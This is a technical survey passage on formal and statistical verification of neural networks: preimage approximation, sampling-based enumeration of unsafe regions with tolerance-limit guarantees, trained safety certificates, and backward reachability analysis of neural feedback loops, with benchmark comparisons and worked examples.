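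| Classifier and set | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, inner | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Convolutional, inner | 36% | 70% | 13% |
| Fully connected, outer | 86% | 94% | 85% |
| Convolutional, outer | 89% | 94% | 89% |

The figures for outer sets are high partly because most patches do not change the label, so the starting region is often a good enough outer set without any splitting. In the cases where at least one method had to split, PREMAP2 completed 61% of the outer sets for the fully connected network and 50% for the convolutional one, compared with 4% and 0% for PREMAP.

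These results extend preimage approximation to networks that PREMAP could rarely handle, but only for small parts of an image. The largest patch changes 108 of the 3,072 color values in a photograph. The first layer of the convolutional network has 28,800 neurons. When a patch leaves more of them unstable, each set of bounds takes longer to compute and the method may need more splits.

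## Finding unsafe regions by sampling with statistical guarantees

PREMAP uses random points to choose its splits and estimate volumes, but it relies on bound propagation to prove that each polytope is valid. Other methods drop this proof and judge each region by sampling alone. This gives a weaker guarantee, but running a network on a few thousand inputs takes much less computation than bounding it tightly, and it works with any architecture.

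When the target is the set of unsafe outputs, a sampling method can make two kinds of claim, each with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. A purity claim puts an upper limit on the share of a reported region that is safe, for example 0.5%. A coverage claim gives the share of all unsafe inputs, by volume, that the reported regions contain.

When regions cover 90% of the unsafe inputs, the other 10% lie outside them, so an input outside the regions isn't guaranteed to be safe. A sound outer set would give that guarantee. An input inside a region may also be safe, whereas every input in a sound inner set is unsafe.

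### What 299 samples can show

Suppose we draw 299 independent, uniformly random inputs from a box and all of them are unsafe. If less than 99% of the box were unsafe, the chance of this happening would be below 0.99^299, which is 4.95%. We can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of the box is unsafe. In general, to show that at least a share R of a box is unsafe, with an error probability of at most δ, we need

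n ≥ ln δ / ln R

samples, all of them unsafe. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

The statistical guarantee follows from Samuel Wilks's 1942 work on tolerance limits. He showed that if we take n random measurements, then with probability 1 − R^n at least a share R of all further measurements will be no smaller than the smallest one so far. Here the measurement is how far an output lies inside the unsafe set. We don't need to know how the measurements are distributed to use this result. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* (2019) notes that it has become popular in the nuclear industry.

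The same 299 samples cannot rule out a small safe pocket. If a pocket fills 0.1% of the box, there is a 74% chance that all 299 samples miss it. Finding, with 95% confidence, a pocket that fills a fraction v of the box takes about 3/v samples, so no finite number of samples can rule out every pocket. A pocket can be wide in every dimension and still have little volume. In a box with ten inputs, a pocket that spans half of each input's range fills 1/1,024 of the volume.

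A safe pocket in a box labeled "unsafe" does little harm, since the engineer only avoids some inputs unnecessarily. But labeling a box "safe" when part of it is unsafe can be dangerous. If all 299 samples are safe, up to 1% of the box could still be unsafe at the same confidence, and a controller might repeatedly steer the system into that 1%.

### Splitting until the samples agree

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, built an algorithm called ε-ProVe around this test. They add a layer to the network so that it outputs a single number, which is negative exactly when the original output is unsafe. The algorithm then works as follows:

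1. Take a box, starting with the whole domain, and run the network on n random inputs from it.
2. If every result is negative, report the box as unsafe. If none is, report it as safe.
3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in two and test each half.
4. Stop when no boxes remain or the remaining ones reach a minimum size. Leave undecided boxes out of both sets.

The lowest and highest sampled outputs give an interval that lies within the network's true output range. Bound propagation gives an interval that contains the true range. ε-ProVe can therefore accept a box that it should have split, while the only mistake bound propagation can cause is an unnecessary split.

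Every additional box is another chance for a misleading sample. For all m reported boxes to meet the purity requirement with an overall confidence of α, Marzari and colleagues require

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

With α = 99.9% and R = 99.5%, one box needs 1,379 samples, while 10,000 boxes need about 3,200 each. The experiments used 3,500 per box. Strictly, m should count every box the algorithm tests, since any test of an impure box could give the wrong result, but 3,500 samples are enough for about 41,000 tests.

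The paper also proves a lower bound on coverage, but its experiments don't meet the conditions for the bound, so the coverage figures are measurements without a guarantee. The true region must divide exactly into boxes, but most ReLU preimages have slanted edges. The smallest permitted box must also fill more than 1 − R of the domain. With R = 99.5%, this would allow fewer than 200 boxes, but the experiments returned up to 2,875.

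For a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 safe boxes that filled 78.5% of the domain. An exact method took almost four hours to find that the true safe share was 79.1%. For a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took a minute and covered 64.7% of the domain, compared with an estimated safe share of 67.6%. It was less precise about rare failures. In one ACAS Xu network, the safe boxes left out 2.5% of the domain, more than three times the estimated unsafe share of 0.75%.

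Marzari and colleagues also used an exact method to check the purity of all 252 safe boxes for another two-input network. They found no unsafe inputs in 250 of them. The other two were 0.03% and 0.05% unsafe, well within the permitted 0.5%, but sampling can miss unsafe pockets this small.

### Fewer boxes from many trees

Repeatedly cutting one domain can produce thousands of small boxes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, a method designed to describe a preimage with fewer boxes. It uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data. Each tree repeatedly splits the input space by comparing one input variable with a threshold, so the final regions, called leaves, are boxes.

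RF-ProVe first runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and labels each one by whether it reaches the target. It then trains shallow trees, with at most five successive cuts, and takes every leaf whose training points all reach the target as a candidate box. A leaf with few training points can meet this condition by chance, so RF-ProVe draws n new samples from each candidate, using the formula above, and keeps the box only if they all reach the target. It continues through the trees until the boxes reach the desired coverage, which it estimates by sampling. Boxes from different trees may overlap, so one large box can cover an area that a single tree would have cut into pieces.

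For the lunar lander controller, the new samples reduced the share of the reported volume that was wrong from 3.5% to 0.3%. They also reduced the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

Two details weaken the guarantee. First, if a leaf already contains n training points, the algorithm accepts it without drawing new ones. Those points are not an independent test, because the tree chose the leaf based on their agreement. Second, the 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so the error probabilities for 136 boxes could add up to 13.6%, even before counting the rejected candidates. Using about 2,360 samples per box instead of 1,379 would reduce the total for the 136 boxes to 0.1%.

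Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP's sound inner sets. Each cell in the table gives the number of boxes or polytopes, the coverage and the time. The coverage target was 90% for VerticalCAS and Dubins rejoin, and 75% for the others.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 122, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
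| Cart-pole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target for Dubins rejoin, where ε-ProVe ran out of memory. RF-ProVe's measured error was at most 0.3% on every task, while PREMAP's polytopes contain no wrong inputs. The comparison did not include the faster PREMAP2.

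High coverage by volume is less reassuring when failures are rare. An unsafe region that fills 1/100,000 of the domain would contain none of the 20,000 training points about 82% of the time, and the trees would then have no data with which to isolate it. Missing it would also barely change the estimated coverage if there were larger unsafe regions elsewhere.

### Using samples to choose the boxes and bounds to prove them

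Sampling can also guide a search without weakening its guarantee. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe when the inputs are affected by Gaussian noise.

The algorithm keeps a list of undecided boxes and always divides the one with the highest probability. It samples points from that box, favors those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and trains a regression tree on them. The tree's leaves become new boxes, which ideally follow the boundary and leave large areas on either side undivided. CROWN then tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Boxes that it cannot prove to be either return to the list.

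These boxes are the "probabilistic hulls" of the title. If the inputs vary independently, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides, which a standard formula gives directly. The limits on the safe probability are

L = total probability of the proved safe boxes,
U = 1 − total probability of the proved unsafe boxes.

The true probability always lies between L and U, with no confidence level attached, even if an unlucky sample leads to poor cuts and a wide range. The boxes also provide a certificate that ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe lack, because everything outside the proved safe boxes is a sound outer set for the unsafe inputs.

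The range can still be too wide to be useful. Li and colleagues tested a safety property on nine ACAS Xu networks. For one network, the safe probability was between 92.3% and 97.2%, so the chance of an unsafe output was between 2.8% and 7.7%. The ranges for the nine networks were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, and each was narrower than the range from ProbStar, an earlier method for ReLU networks. But ProbStar gave a lower upper limit on the safe probability for eight of the nine networks, so it identified more of the unsafe probability. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the new method's ranges were between 8 and 65 points wide. A 65-point range is too wide to show more than very little about safety, although ProbStar's was wider, at 72 points.

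### Training a safety certificate on regions instead of points

The limits of statistical guarantees matter less when a later step checks the result. One example is training a safety certificate, a function that identifies states from which a controlled system will stay safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis defines such a certificate using a function h(x), which is positive when state x breaks a safety rule, for example when a car leaves its lane, and zero or negative otherwise. For a fixed controller, the certificate V(x) is the highest value that h will ever reach if the system starts at x. If V(x) ≤ 0, the system never breaks the rule.

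Computing V on a grid becomes infeasible with many state variables, so researchers train a neural network to approximate it. The approximation may be wrong, so they also verify two conditions for every state with V(x) ≤ 0:

- h(x) ≤ 0, so the state is safe now.
- V(f(x)) ≤ 0, where f(x) is the next state, so the system remains in the certified region.

Applying the second condition again at each step shows that all later states are safe too. The network only has to satisfy both conditions, not match the true V. States that violate either condition form a preimage, and the certificate is valid exactly when that preimage is empty.

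Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained these certificates on counterexamples. A gradient attack starts from a random state in the certified region and moves it toward a violation. Training then adjusts the network to remove the violations found. When the attack finds no more, a mixed-integer program checks the whole state space. This exact check can take hours, even for a small network with four state variables. Yang and colleagues note that training can fail if the attack searches too narrowly and keeps missing violations that the exact check finds.

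*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (October 2026) replaces the gradient attack with a method similar to RF-ProVe. The training loop has five steps:

1. Sample states, label those that violate a condition and use a forest of trees to find boxes that cover most of the violations.
2. Sample new states from these boxes and keep only actual violations.
3. Train the network on them, and recompute the boxes at regular intervals as the network changes.
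4. If the boxes provide too few violations, search near the known ones.
5. After a set number of rounds without new violations, run the exact verifier. If it finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and continue.

An impure box only wastes some samples, because step 2 checks every state. If the boxes miss a small region of violations, the exact verifier finds it before certifying the network. The final certificate is therefore a proof, even though the search for training data is statistical.

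The team compared both methods on five control tasks, with three random starts for each. They measured the certified share, the percentage of safe states that the certificate includes. To estimate which states are safe, they simulated each one for 100 steps.

| Task (state variables) | Certified share, gradient attack | Certified share, enumeration | Time, gradient attack | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
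| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| RoboRacer car (4) | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on average for every task, though the gradient attack's times for the unicycle and the robot arm varied so much that the standard deviation exceeded the mean in both cases. Enumeration's larger certified region for the robot arm is more convincing, because the difference of 21 points is much greater than the variation between runs. For the cart-pole, enumeration certified a slightly smaller region, which the team attributes to boxes fitting the curved boundary of the violations poorly.

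Another test replaced the boxes with uniform sampling from the whole state space. For the pendulum, this increased the average number of training rounds from 1,563 to 1,934. For the robot arm, uniform sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 rounds, while enumeration needed 2,129. Locating the violations therefore seems to matter more when there are more state variables.

The team also used the RoboRacer certificate as a shield for a small racing car. Before each action, the shield calculates the next state and checks whether V is still at most zero. If not, it switches to the backup controller for which the team verified the certificate. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the car crashed every time with its usual controller, four times with the backup controller alone, and never with the shield. The proof covers a simplified model of the car in a corridor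 of constant width, but the simulation added steering delays and other disturbances, so the evidence for those conditions is again statistical. By the same calculation as for the 299 samples, five runs without a crash show, at 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 45%.

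## Tracing an obstacle back through a controller with linear dynamics

A network that steers a vehicle makes a new decision every moment, and each decision changes the situation in which it makes the next. To find the states from which a vehicle will hit something in five seconds, an engineer has to trace the collision back through every decision in those five seconds, and through the vehicle's motion between them. A system of this kind is a neural feedback loop. At each time step, the network reads the current state x and chooses a control u = π(x), and the dynamics (the rules of motion) determine the next state. In the simplest case, the dynamics are linear:

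next state = Ax + Bu + c,

where A and B are known matrices and c is a known vector.

The usual test case is the double integrator, an object that moves along a line with a controllable acceleration u. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v. With steps of one second, the next position and velocity are

p′ = p + v + 0.5u,
v′ = v + u.

The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained to imitate a conventional controller that plans several steps ahead. In the version that Kotha and colleagues used to test INVPROP, the obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5.0 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, so an object that passes through those positions at a speed above 0.25 doesn't count as hitting it.

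The t-step backward reachable set of an obstacle contains every state from which the system, under the network's policy, is in the obstacle after t steps. If over-approximations of these sets for t = 1 through 10 all exclude the current state, the system won't be in the obstacle at any of the next ten steps.

### Where working backward succeeds

In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) compared the two directions on a robot that moves across a plane. The robot's state is its position, and a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons sets its velocity along each axis. They trained the network to guide the robot from left to right around a square obstacle centered on the origin, with sides 2 units long.

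They first placed the robot's starting area to the left of the obstacle and slightly above its center line. Every path from there passes above the obstacle, and forward analysis proved the robot safe. They then moved the starting area down to the center line, so that some paths pass above the obstacle and others below. The forward proof failed this time because their method encloses all possible positions at each step in one convex set. This set also covers the space between the two groups of paths, where the obstacle is.

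Splitting the starting area would help only if the cut followed the exact line where the network's decision changes, because any piece that straddles this line still leads to paths on both sides.

Working backward avoids the problem because the network steers away from the obstacle, so few states lead into it. The outer sets stayed close to the obstacle, and none of the nine that Rober and colleagues computed touched the starting area. This proves that the robot won't be inside the obstacle at the end of any of the next nine one-second steps, although it could still pass through a corner of the obstacle between steps. The backward analysis took 2.35 seconds, and the failed forward analysis took 0.5 seconds.

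A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't switch abruptly from steering up to steering down. Some robots between the two groups must therefore go almost straight ahead. These robots are also safe if the network imitates its training data well. On the center line to the left of the obstacle, the forward speed in the training data is 1 + 2/x, where x is the robot's horizontal position. This speed falls to zero at x = −2, so the robot slows to a halt one unit short of the obstacle.

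Rober and colleagues also trained a faulty network that directs some robots toward the obstacle. The outer sets for five and six steps overlapped the starting area, so the method correctly did not certify the robot. An overlap alone doesn't prove there will be a collision, but simulated robots did reach the obstacle in six seconds.

Backward analysis has its own weakness because the target set gives no information about which earlier states are realistic. If any velocity is possible, an object can reach the obstacle in one step from very far away. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, which extends this work, therefore requires the engineer to specify an operating region that contains all plausible states.

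### From possible controls to actual ones

The basic algorithm, BReach-LP, never runs the network in reverse. For one time step it works as follows:

1. Ignore the network and find the candidate states, from which at least one permitted control leads into the target. For each state variable, two linear programs find the lowest and highest values for which Ax + Bu + c is in the target and u is within the control limits. The results form a box.
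2. Use CROWN to bound the network over this box. This gives linear functions L and U with L(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the box.
3. Solve the linear programs again, but require L(x) ≤ u ≤ U(x) and keep x in the candidate box. The new, smaller box is the outer set.

The network's control always lies between L(x) and U(x), so step 3 cannot exclude a state that leads into the target. Rober and colleagues call the candidate states the "backreachable set". This set depends only on the dynamics and the control limits, and provides the bounded region that forward methods such as CROWN need.

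The double integrator shows how much each step contributes. Solving its equations for the earlier state gives

p = p′ − v′ + 0.5u,
v = v′ − u.

If the controller can choose any u from −1 to 1, the candidate states have positions from 3.75 to 5.75 and velocities from −1.25 to 1.25, a box with 20 times the area of the obstacle. If CROWN shows that the network always brakes in this box, with u between −1 and −0.4, the position must be between 3.75 and 5.05 and the velocity between 0.15 and 1.25, which removes 71% of the box. The removed states include all those in which the object is standing still or moving backward, because braking would leave it moving backward too fast to count as a hit.

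The bounds in step 2 are loose if the candidate box is large, so BReach-LP can split the box into a grid. With n state variables, r cells and T time steps, step 3 requires 2nrT linear programs, and r grows exponentially with n if the grid is uniform.

### How the error grows

To go back several steps, BReach-LP uses the outer set for one step as the target for the next. If one set wrongly includes a state, the next set includes all the states that lead to that state, so the error accumulates. Researchers call this the wrapping effect because it comes from repeatedly wrapping a set in a simpler shape.

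Over-approximation can be severe even when there is no uncertainty about the controller. If the double integrator uses the simple rule u = −0.5p − v instead of a network, and there are no control limits, the earlier state is exactly p = −2v′ and v = 2p′ + 3v′. The table shows the areas after tracing the obstacle back three steps. The last column gives the areas when the set is boxed at every step, as in BReach-LP.

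| Steps back | True area | Tightest box around the true set | Box computed one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 71.5 | 731.5 |

After three steps, the computed box is 46 times as large as the true set. The poor fit of a single box accounts for a factor of 4.5, and repeated boxing for a further factor of 10. The true set also grows, because this rule steers the object toward rest at the origin, and tracing states backward through a controller that brings them closer together spreads them apart.

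ReBReach-LP, the second algorithm of Rober and colleagues, reduces the accumulated error with another round of linear programs. It first runs BReach-LP to get an outer set and a pair of control bounds for every step. It then recomputes each set, requiring the state to pass through all the later sets and reach the original target under controls that satisfy the bounds at every step. In the example above, these constraints would describe the motion exactly, so the linear programs would find the tightest box, with an area of 71.5 instead of 731.5. With a network, the control bounds still leave some error.

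Rober and colleagues measured the error as the excess area of the final box divided by the area of the tightest box around the true set. For the double integrator, BReach-LP had an error of 21.96 and took 1.3 seconds. ReBReach-LP reduced the error by 88%, to 2.74, and took 3.4 seconds.

The extended paper combines the two algorithms into HyBReach-LP, which applies the constraints for the whole path in the first pass and skips the second. In a new comparison, its error was 4.68, compared with 24.5 for BReach-LP and 2.97 for ReBReach-LP. With a faster way of setting up the linear programs, it took no longer than BReach-LP.

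### Splitting the candidates and splitting the target

HyBReach-LP can use guided partitioning instead of a uniform grid, which processes many cells that cannot affect the result. It first simulates random candidate states and draws a box around those that reach the target. Every valid outer box must contain this sampled box, so splitting inside it cannot tighten the result. The algorithm repeatedly splits the piece that extends farthest from the sampled box, and stops splitting pieces in which no state satisfies the constraints. As in PREMAP, the samples affect only where to split, not soundness. On the double integrator, guided partitioning took 2 seconds to reach the lowest error that the method could achieve, while a uniform 12 × 12 grid had not reached it after 5 seconds.

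That lowest error is still above zero because splitting the candidate states tightens the control bounds only for the current step. The constraints for later steps use one pair of bounds for each whole set, so a path can satisfy these bounds and pass through every outer set without passing through the true sets.

Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, first tested whether replacing the upright boxes with rotated ones would remove this limit, but the error still stopped falling as they added pieces. They then split the obstacle as well. Each piece of the obstacle has smaller backward reachable sets than the whole, so the control bounds can be tighter at every step of the path.

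Splitting only the target worked worst, because even a small target can have a large set of candidate states. Splitting both the target and the candidate states worked best. With the target whole and the candidate states split into 144 pieces, the error had levelled off. With the target split into 16 pieces and the candidate states for each split into up to 9, for at most 144 combinations, the error after five steps was close to zero. Rober and colleagues report that splitting both gave nearly ten times less error than splitting either alone for the same computing time.

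### DRIP: using each outer set as the next domain

All these algorithms first bound the network over the candidate states, most of which never reach the target under the network's policy. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) adds a loop that gradually removes them. After computing an outer set, it bounds the network again over that set alone, which gives tighter bounds and a smaller outer set, and then repeats the process. Every outer set contains the true set, so the loop never discards a state that reaches the target.

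In the braking example, the first pass left positions from 3.75 to 5.05 and velocities from 0.15 to 1.25. Suppose CROWN bounds u between −1 and −0.7 over this smaller box. The next outer set has positions from 3.75 to 4.9 and velocities from 0.45 to 1.25, so its area is about a third smaller. INVPROP uses the same cycle but also uses the target to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons.

DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes. Suppose the target consists of the states y that satisfy Hy ≤ d. DRIP treats the network and the dynamics as one function and uses CROWN to find a matrix M and a vector n such that

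Mx + n ≤ H · (next state)

for every x in the current outer set. If x leads into the target, the right-hand side is at most d, so x must satisfy Mx + n ≤ d. DRIP adds these inequalities to the outer set without solving a linear program. As in PREMAP, the user doesn't have to choose the directions of the new faces.

The next round has to run CROWN over a polytope, while earlier methods could only run it over a box. DRIP represents each point of the polytope as a weighted average of its corners, x = Vs, where the columns of V are the corners and the weights s are nonnegative and add up to 1. Multiplying by V is a linear operation, so it can serve as an extra first layer of the network. The minimum of a linear function over all such weights is its smallest coefficient plus any constant, so it is as easy to compute as the minimum over a box.

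Everett and colleagues tested these changes one at a time on the double integrator. With boxes, five rounds of refinement helped a lot, but further rounds made no difference. Polytopes made the first three of the five backward sets almost exact, and running CROWN over the polytopes tightened the last two. The full method reduced the final error by a factor of 371 in about 0.3 seconds, without splitting. That factor is relative to BReach-LP, however, whose error ReBReach-LP had already reduced by a factor of eight.

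On the ground robot, DRIP proved something stronger than safety for nine steps. Everett and colleagues split the obstacle into four parts and ran 15 rounds for each. The combined one-step outer set then lay entirely inside the obstacle. To enter the obstacle for the first time, a robot would have to be outside it at one step and inside it at the next. But every state that leads into the obstacle in one step is already inside, so a robot that starts outside can never enter, however many steps it takes. (As before, this applies only to positions at the ends of steps.)

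The number of inequalities describing a polytope can grow exponentially with the number of time steps. Each round can add as many inequalities as the target has, and the finished polytope becomes the target for the next step. With two state variables and five rounds per step, there can be up to 24 inequalities after one step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five. In higher dimensions, a polytope can also have far more corners than faces. Everett and colleagues give a variant that avoids computing the corners by putting a box around the polytope before each use of CROWN. They also suggest replacing the polytope with a simpler outer set if it becomes too complicated, but they didn't need to do so in their tests.

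### Ten steps as one network

Kotha and colleagues turn the whole sequence of steps into a single network, so they don't have to use one outer set as the target for the next. One step of the double integrator, including the controller and the motion, becomes a network with three layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons. The old state has to pass through the ReLUs unchanged so that the last layer can add it to the effect of the control. They keep it unchanged with the same shift as in the out-of-distribution classifier.

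Ten copies in a row have 30 layers. At each of the nine joins between copies, two linear layers meet with no activation between them and merge into one, which leaves 21 layers. The obstacle is now a constraint on the network's output, and the state ten seconds earlier is its input. INVPROP can therefore compute the outer set for each step directly from the true obstacle. This removes the wrapping effect, but the triangle relaxations still introduce error, and longer sequences contain more of them. To save time, INVPROP reuses many of the bounds on hidden neurons from the sequence that is one step shorter.

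Kotha and colleagues compared the two approaches after ten steps, using 40 half-spaces for INVPROP.

| | ReBReach-LP | INVPROP |
|---|---|---|
| Input splitting | yes | no |
| Approximation ratio | 4,021 | 1.46 |
| Time | 42.9 s | 17.9 s |

INVPROP's outer set is about 2,750 times smaller than ReBReach-LP's. The volumes are estimates from a million random samples, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Some of the difference comes from comparing a box with a polygon that can have up to 40 sides. Most of it probably comes from accumulated error, since ReBReach-LP's sets became looser with each step while INVPROP's remained tight.

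Kotha and colleagues left DRIP, which would have been a stronger competitor, out of the comparison because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps. They say INVPROP also gave tighter bounds in preliminary experiments, but they don't report the figures.

### A quadrotor with six state variables

The second benchmark is a simplified model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The model has three double integrators, one for each direction in space, so it has three positions, three velocities and three controls. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* introduced this benchmark, using a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The drone starts about 5 units from the center of the obstacle, a cube with sides 2 units long, and flies toward it at about 1 unit per second. The target set contains the states in which the drone is inside the cube and each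 velocity is between −1 and 1.

With six state variables, splitting takes much more computation. A uniform grid needed five divisions per variable, or 15,625 cells, to prove the drone safe, which took 3,796 seconds. Setting up the linear programs more efficiently and skipping those that could not change the result reduced the time to 1,365 seconds. Guided partitioning, with a limit of 750 pieces, reduced it to 28 seconds. The first outer set lay inside the obstacle, so one step was enough to prove safety for all later steps, as with the ground robot.

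Kotha and colleagues computed a box around the three positions from which the drone could enter the obstacle in one step.

| Method | Volume of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP, no partitions | 64 | 11.8 s |
| ReBReach-LP, 15,625 partitions | 0.064 | 662.2 s |
| INVPROP, no splitting | 0.0000249 | 213.8 s |

According to the paper's text, INVPROP's box is 257 times smaller than ReBReach-LP's best result, but the volumes in the table imply a factor of about 2,570. The text also gives a speedup of 3.29, while the running times imply 3.1. Both mismatches remain in the version Kotha and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference. A misplaced decimal point would explain the first, but the paper doesn't show whether the error is in the text or the table.

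Even the smaller factor is a large improvement in tightness, but it probably doesn't change the safety result for this maneuver, since a uniform grid of 15,625 cells was already enough to prove the drone safe. The speed comparison also depends on the baseline. The number of partitions matches the uniform grid, but guided partitioning had proved the same maneuver safe in 28 seconds, about an eighth of INVPROP's time. That run used different hardware, however, and no volume was reported for its outer set.

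## Nonlinear systems: meeting forward analysis halfway

A car's dynamics are nonlinear. At speed v and heading θ, its position changes at a rate of v cos θ in one direction and v sin θ in the other, which no fixed matrices A and B can reproduce. To trace a collision back through such a system, an algorithm has to enclose the nonlinear dynamics between linear pieces before it can use the techniques for linear loops.

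*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* did this with an algorithm called BReach-MILP and tried it on a nonlinear version of the robot that drives around a square obstacle. The network now chose the robot's speed and heading. The outer sets for nine steps proved the robot safe. Unexpectedly, they moved further to the right at each step, into an area where the robot should already have been driving away, whereas in the linear version they had stayed close to the obstacle.

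The cause was how the designers had represented angles. Headings ran from 0 to 2π, both of which point right. To the right of the obstacle, the training data had headings near 0 just above the center line and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between the two it had to output π, which points left, back into the obstacle. The robot started on the other side, so the proof still held. According to the paper, headings from −π to π would have put the fault on the starting side and made the system unsafe.

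BReach-MILP needs a lot of computation for larger systems. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, from March 2026, introduces faster ways to compute outer and inner sets. Its combined method, FaBRIC, runs the analysis backward for only the last few steps and forward for the rest.

### States that may reach a set and states that must

FaBRIC allows for disturbances, such as gusts of wind, so one state can have many possible successors. A state *may* reach the target in t steps if at least one of the possible states t steps later is in the target, and it *must* reach the target if all of them are.

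Suppose a position x changes to x/2 + e in one step, where the disturbance e can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the target is the interval [1, 2]. The next position is then between x/2 − 0.1 and x/2 + 0.1. This range overlaps the target if x is in [1.8, 4.2], the may set, and lies wholly inside it if x is in [2.2, 3.8], the must set. From x = 2, the next position is between 0.9 and 1.1, so whether the system reaches the target depends on the disturbance.

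If the target is a collision, x = 2 is dangerous, so a safety proof has to exclude the whole may set. This requires an outer approximation of the may set, because an outer approximation of the must set could leave out x = 2, which would then be wrongly classified as safe. If the target is a goal, a proof needs an inner approximation of the must set, because an inner approximation of the may set could include x = 2, from which the system might miss the goal.

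Larger disturbances shrink the must set and enlarge the may set. If e can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6, the possible next positions span 1.2 units and can't all fit in a target 1 unit wide, so the must set is empty. The may set grows to [0.8, 5.2].

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, a short January 2026 paper by the same team (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues), did not make this distinction and used the must definition for both goals and collisions. Its program for outer sets was still sound for collisions because it let the solver choose the disturbance, which gives the may set.

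### Enclosing the dynamics

FaBRIC's algorithm for outer sets, DRiPy, handles nonlinear dynamics using the approach of OvertPoly, the forward method that Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Polyhedral Enclosures*. OvertPoly bounds a function of one variable with chords and tangents. Where the curve bends upward, a chord between two of its points lies above it and a tangent lies below it, so OvertPoly joins several chords into an upper bound and several tangents into a lower one. It places the joints to minimize the area between each bound and the curve. Where the curve bends downward, the tangents form the upper bound and the chords form the lower one.

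For a function of several variables, such as v cos θ, OvertPoly computes a lower and an upper bound at each point of a grid. It divides the grid into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and connects the bounds at the corners of each one. Together, the resulting solids contain the function's graph. A mixed-integer program can represent them with binary variables that select one solid.

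To go back one step, DRiPy finds the lowest and highest possible value of each state variable, subject to

x′ = x + δ(y + u + e),

where x is the earlier state, x′ is the next state, δ is the length of a time step, y lies in the enclosure of the dynamics at x, u is the network's control and e is a permitted disturbance. The state x must be in the operating domain and x′ in the target. The program encodes every ReLU exactly, with the same kind of 0-or-1 variable as the integer program that Kotha and colleagues compared with INVPROP. A system with six state variables needs 12 of these programs, and the answers form a box that contains the may set.

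The first box is usually loose because the enclosures must cover the whole domain. DRiPy therefore uses DRIP's loop, which makes the box the new domain, rebuilds the enclosures over it and solves the programs again. Enclosures of smooth functions get much tighter on smaller domains. For a chord of x², halving the domain's width cuts the largest error to a quarter, from 1 on [0, 2] to 0.25 on [0, 1]. DRiPy stops when a round shrinks the box by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds.

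BReach-MILP also reduces the domain before it encodes the network, but only once, to the same kind of candidate states that BReach-LP uses. This reduction requires known control limits, and it removes little if those limits are wide.

To analyze several steps, DRiPy can use each box as the target for the step before, as BReach-LP does. To limit the wrapping effect, it can instead combine several copies of the network and the dynamics in one joint program. Each extra step then adds another set of binary variables. A hybrid version computes the boxes one step at a time, then uses them as small domains for the joint program.

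### How much tighter the outer sets are

The team tested FaBRIC on three systems from the ARCH competition, which compares tools for verifying controlled systems. TORA, a cart stabilized by a rotating actuator, has four state variables, and its only nonlinear term is a small sine. The unicycle, a simple car model, also has four state variables and follows the speed-and-heading dynamics described above. The attitude-control system turns a rigid aircraft. It has six state variables, and its dynamics multiply up to three of them together. For each system, the team trained a small, a medium and a large network.

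The comparison used HyBReach-MILP, a variant of BReach-MILP that encodes several steps jointly. For the medium networks, the table gives the computing time and the volume of the outer set after five steps back from the unsafe set.

| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
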